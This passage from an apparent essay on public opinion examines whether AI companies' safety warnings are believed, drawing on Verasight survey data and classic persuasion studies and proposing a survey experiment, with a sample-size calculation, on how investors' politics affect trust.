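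Conversely, people can believe a warning without trusting whoever gave it. In Verasight's survey, 46% were very concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control or shut down, and another 39% were somewhat concerned. Asking about a list of frightening possibilities tends to produce high numbers, and 65% were also at least somewhat concerned about falling behind China. Still, the 85% who worried about losing control must include many of the 43% who thought the companies' proposals were self-serving, which means that many people believe the danger is real and think Anthropic is exploiting it.

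### An experiment on investors' politics

To test whether investors' politics damage a company's credibility, a researcher has to vary only the politics. Verasight ran a small experiment roughly like this in its June survey, which asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund. Verasight told a random half of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and told the other half only that "a Senator" had.

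Support was 64% with Sanders's name and 69% without it. With about 845 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error on that difference is slightly more than five points after allowing for the survey's weighting, so his name may have made no difference. Strong support and strong opposition were each three points higher with the name. That would fit a famous politician pleasing his admirers and irritating his opponents, but differences that small could also be chance. The experiment also measured support for a policy, not belief in a claim.

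Older research gives reason to expect an effect. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a harsh welfare plan and told some of them which party backed it. Those who knew the party's position mostly followed it, whatever the plan contained, and denied that it had influenced them. An investor is a much weaker signal than a party's official position, so his effect should be smaller.

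A company may also gain credibility by speaking against its own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested this in 1966 by having people read the opinions of a convicted criminal. He persuaded very few when he argued that prosecutors had too much power, but was quite persuasive when he argued for giving them more. A developer that calls its own product dangerous also seems to be speaking against its interest. But the effect depends on readers thinking that the statement will hurt the speaker. Readers who accept Sacks's theory that fear helps Anthropic win favourable rules have no such reason to find its warnings more convincing.

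An experiment on AI companies could combine these ideas. Everyone would read the same short statement from an invented developer, saying that its newest model could help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. An invented company is better than Anthropic for this purpose, because people who already know Anthropic may also know who its investors are. The researcher would then vary three facts at random:

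- the main investor, who is a large donor to Democrats, a large donor to Republicans, or not mentioned;
- whether the company has refused a contract worth 5% of its revenue on safety grounds;
- whether an independent laboratory has repeated the tests and got the same result.

Afterwards each person would rate the company from 0 to 100 to measure liking, and choose between a free month of its product and a free month of a competitor's to measure use. To measure belief, they would give the probability that the model is that dangerous, then the probability that the company's leaders think so. The two probabilities need separate questions because some people, like those in Verasight's survey, fear AI and also distrust the companies.

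The main comparison would be between people who read that the investor supports their own party and people who read that he supports the other one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in belief, if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 3² ≈ 1,090 people

Adding a third group, who read nothing about an investor, brings the sample to about 3,300 Democrats and Republicans, roughly twice the size of Verasight's survey. The same sample can be used for the other two facts. Any of the organisations that spent millions on November's elections could easily afford the survey.

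Suppose an investor from the other party lowered people's liking for a company by ten points and their belief in the danger it warns about by one. Accusations about investors would then hurt the company's image but barely affect its warnings. If belief also fell by ten points, the company would have a serious problem. If that loss disappeared once an independent laboratory confirmed the company's tests, a developer worried about seeming partisan would do better to pay for outside testing than to look for investors with different politics.
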